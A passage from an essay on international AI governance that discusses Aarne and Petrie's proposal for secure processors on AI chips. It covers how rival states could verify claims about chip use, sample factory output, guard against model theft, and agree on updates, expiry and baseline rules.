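If a body wrote a specification for both sides, someone would still have to make sure that they followed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study commissioned by ARIA, proposes to help with this by giving each AI chip a second, secure processor that can confirm what the chip has done and restrict what it may do. States could use these processors only to verify each other's claims, or they could load an agreed set of rules for the chips themselves to enforce.

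A trusted processor could confirm that the laboratory's chips were running the AI system covered by the proof, which a certificate alone cannot show, but the governments could not use the processor to judge whether B's outbreak model was better than A's.

Rivals would first have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie cite Dual_EC_DRBG as a reason careful review of an existing design may not satisfy a suspicious state. Rivals could instead design the parts jointly and make every participant justify each choice. They could also put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, and both blocs would still have to trust the casing around the part that compares the outputs.

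Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they take a random sample of about one finished device in 1,000 and examine it in great detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The sample helps against a government that wants to train a large model in secret, because that takes many chips. It is almost no help against someone trying to steal a model. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, and the sample would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including that device. They therefore add other layers, including random allocation of devices to customers and help from national intelligence agencies.

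Aarne and Petrie are less definite about who would write the rules. They expect states would eventually need an international body to set the hardware standard, oversee production, keep a register of chips and decide which chips count. No such body exists, and ARIA now thinks timely international consensus on its original plan is less likely.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme for changing the rules, a group of approvers has to agree to each update, which protects every approver against abuse by the others. A supermajority could decide instead. With only two governments, a supermajority means both of them, so each would have a veto, as the United States and China would over large training runs in MIRI's draft agreement. Aarne and Petrie would also have updates expire after a limited time, though they could be extended if the approvers disagree, and would keep a baseline set of rules as a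 fallback and a "bill of rights".

Expiry would stop either government from using its veto to keep an outdated model in force. But it would make the baseline very important, because the baseline is what applies if the governments fail to agree. Suppose the rules that let the laboratory's AI approve orders expire every year. If the baseline forbids such approvals, B can close the laboratory by refusing to renew the rules. If the baseline permits everything, A can refuse any stricter update and wait for the current rules to expire. The two governments would have to negotiate the baseline as carefully as the rules.
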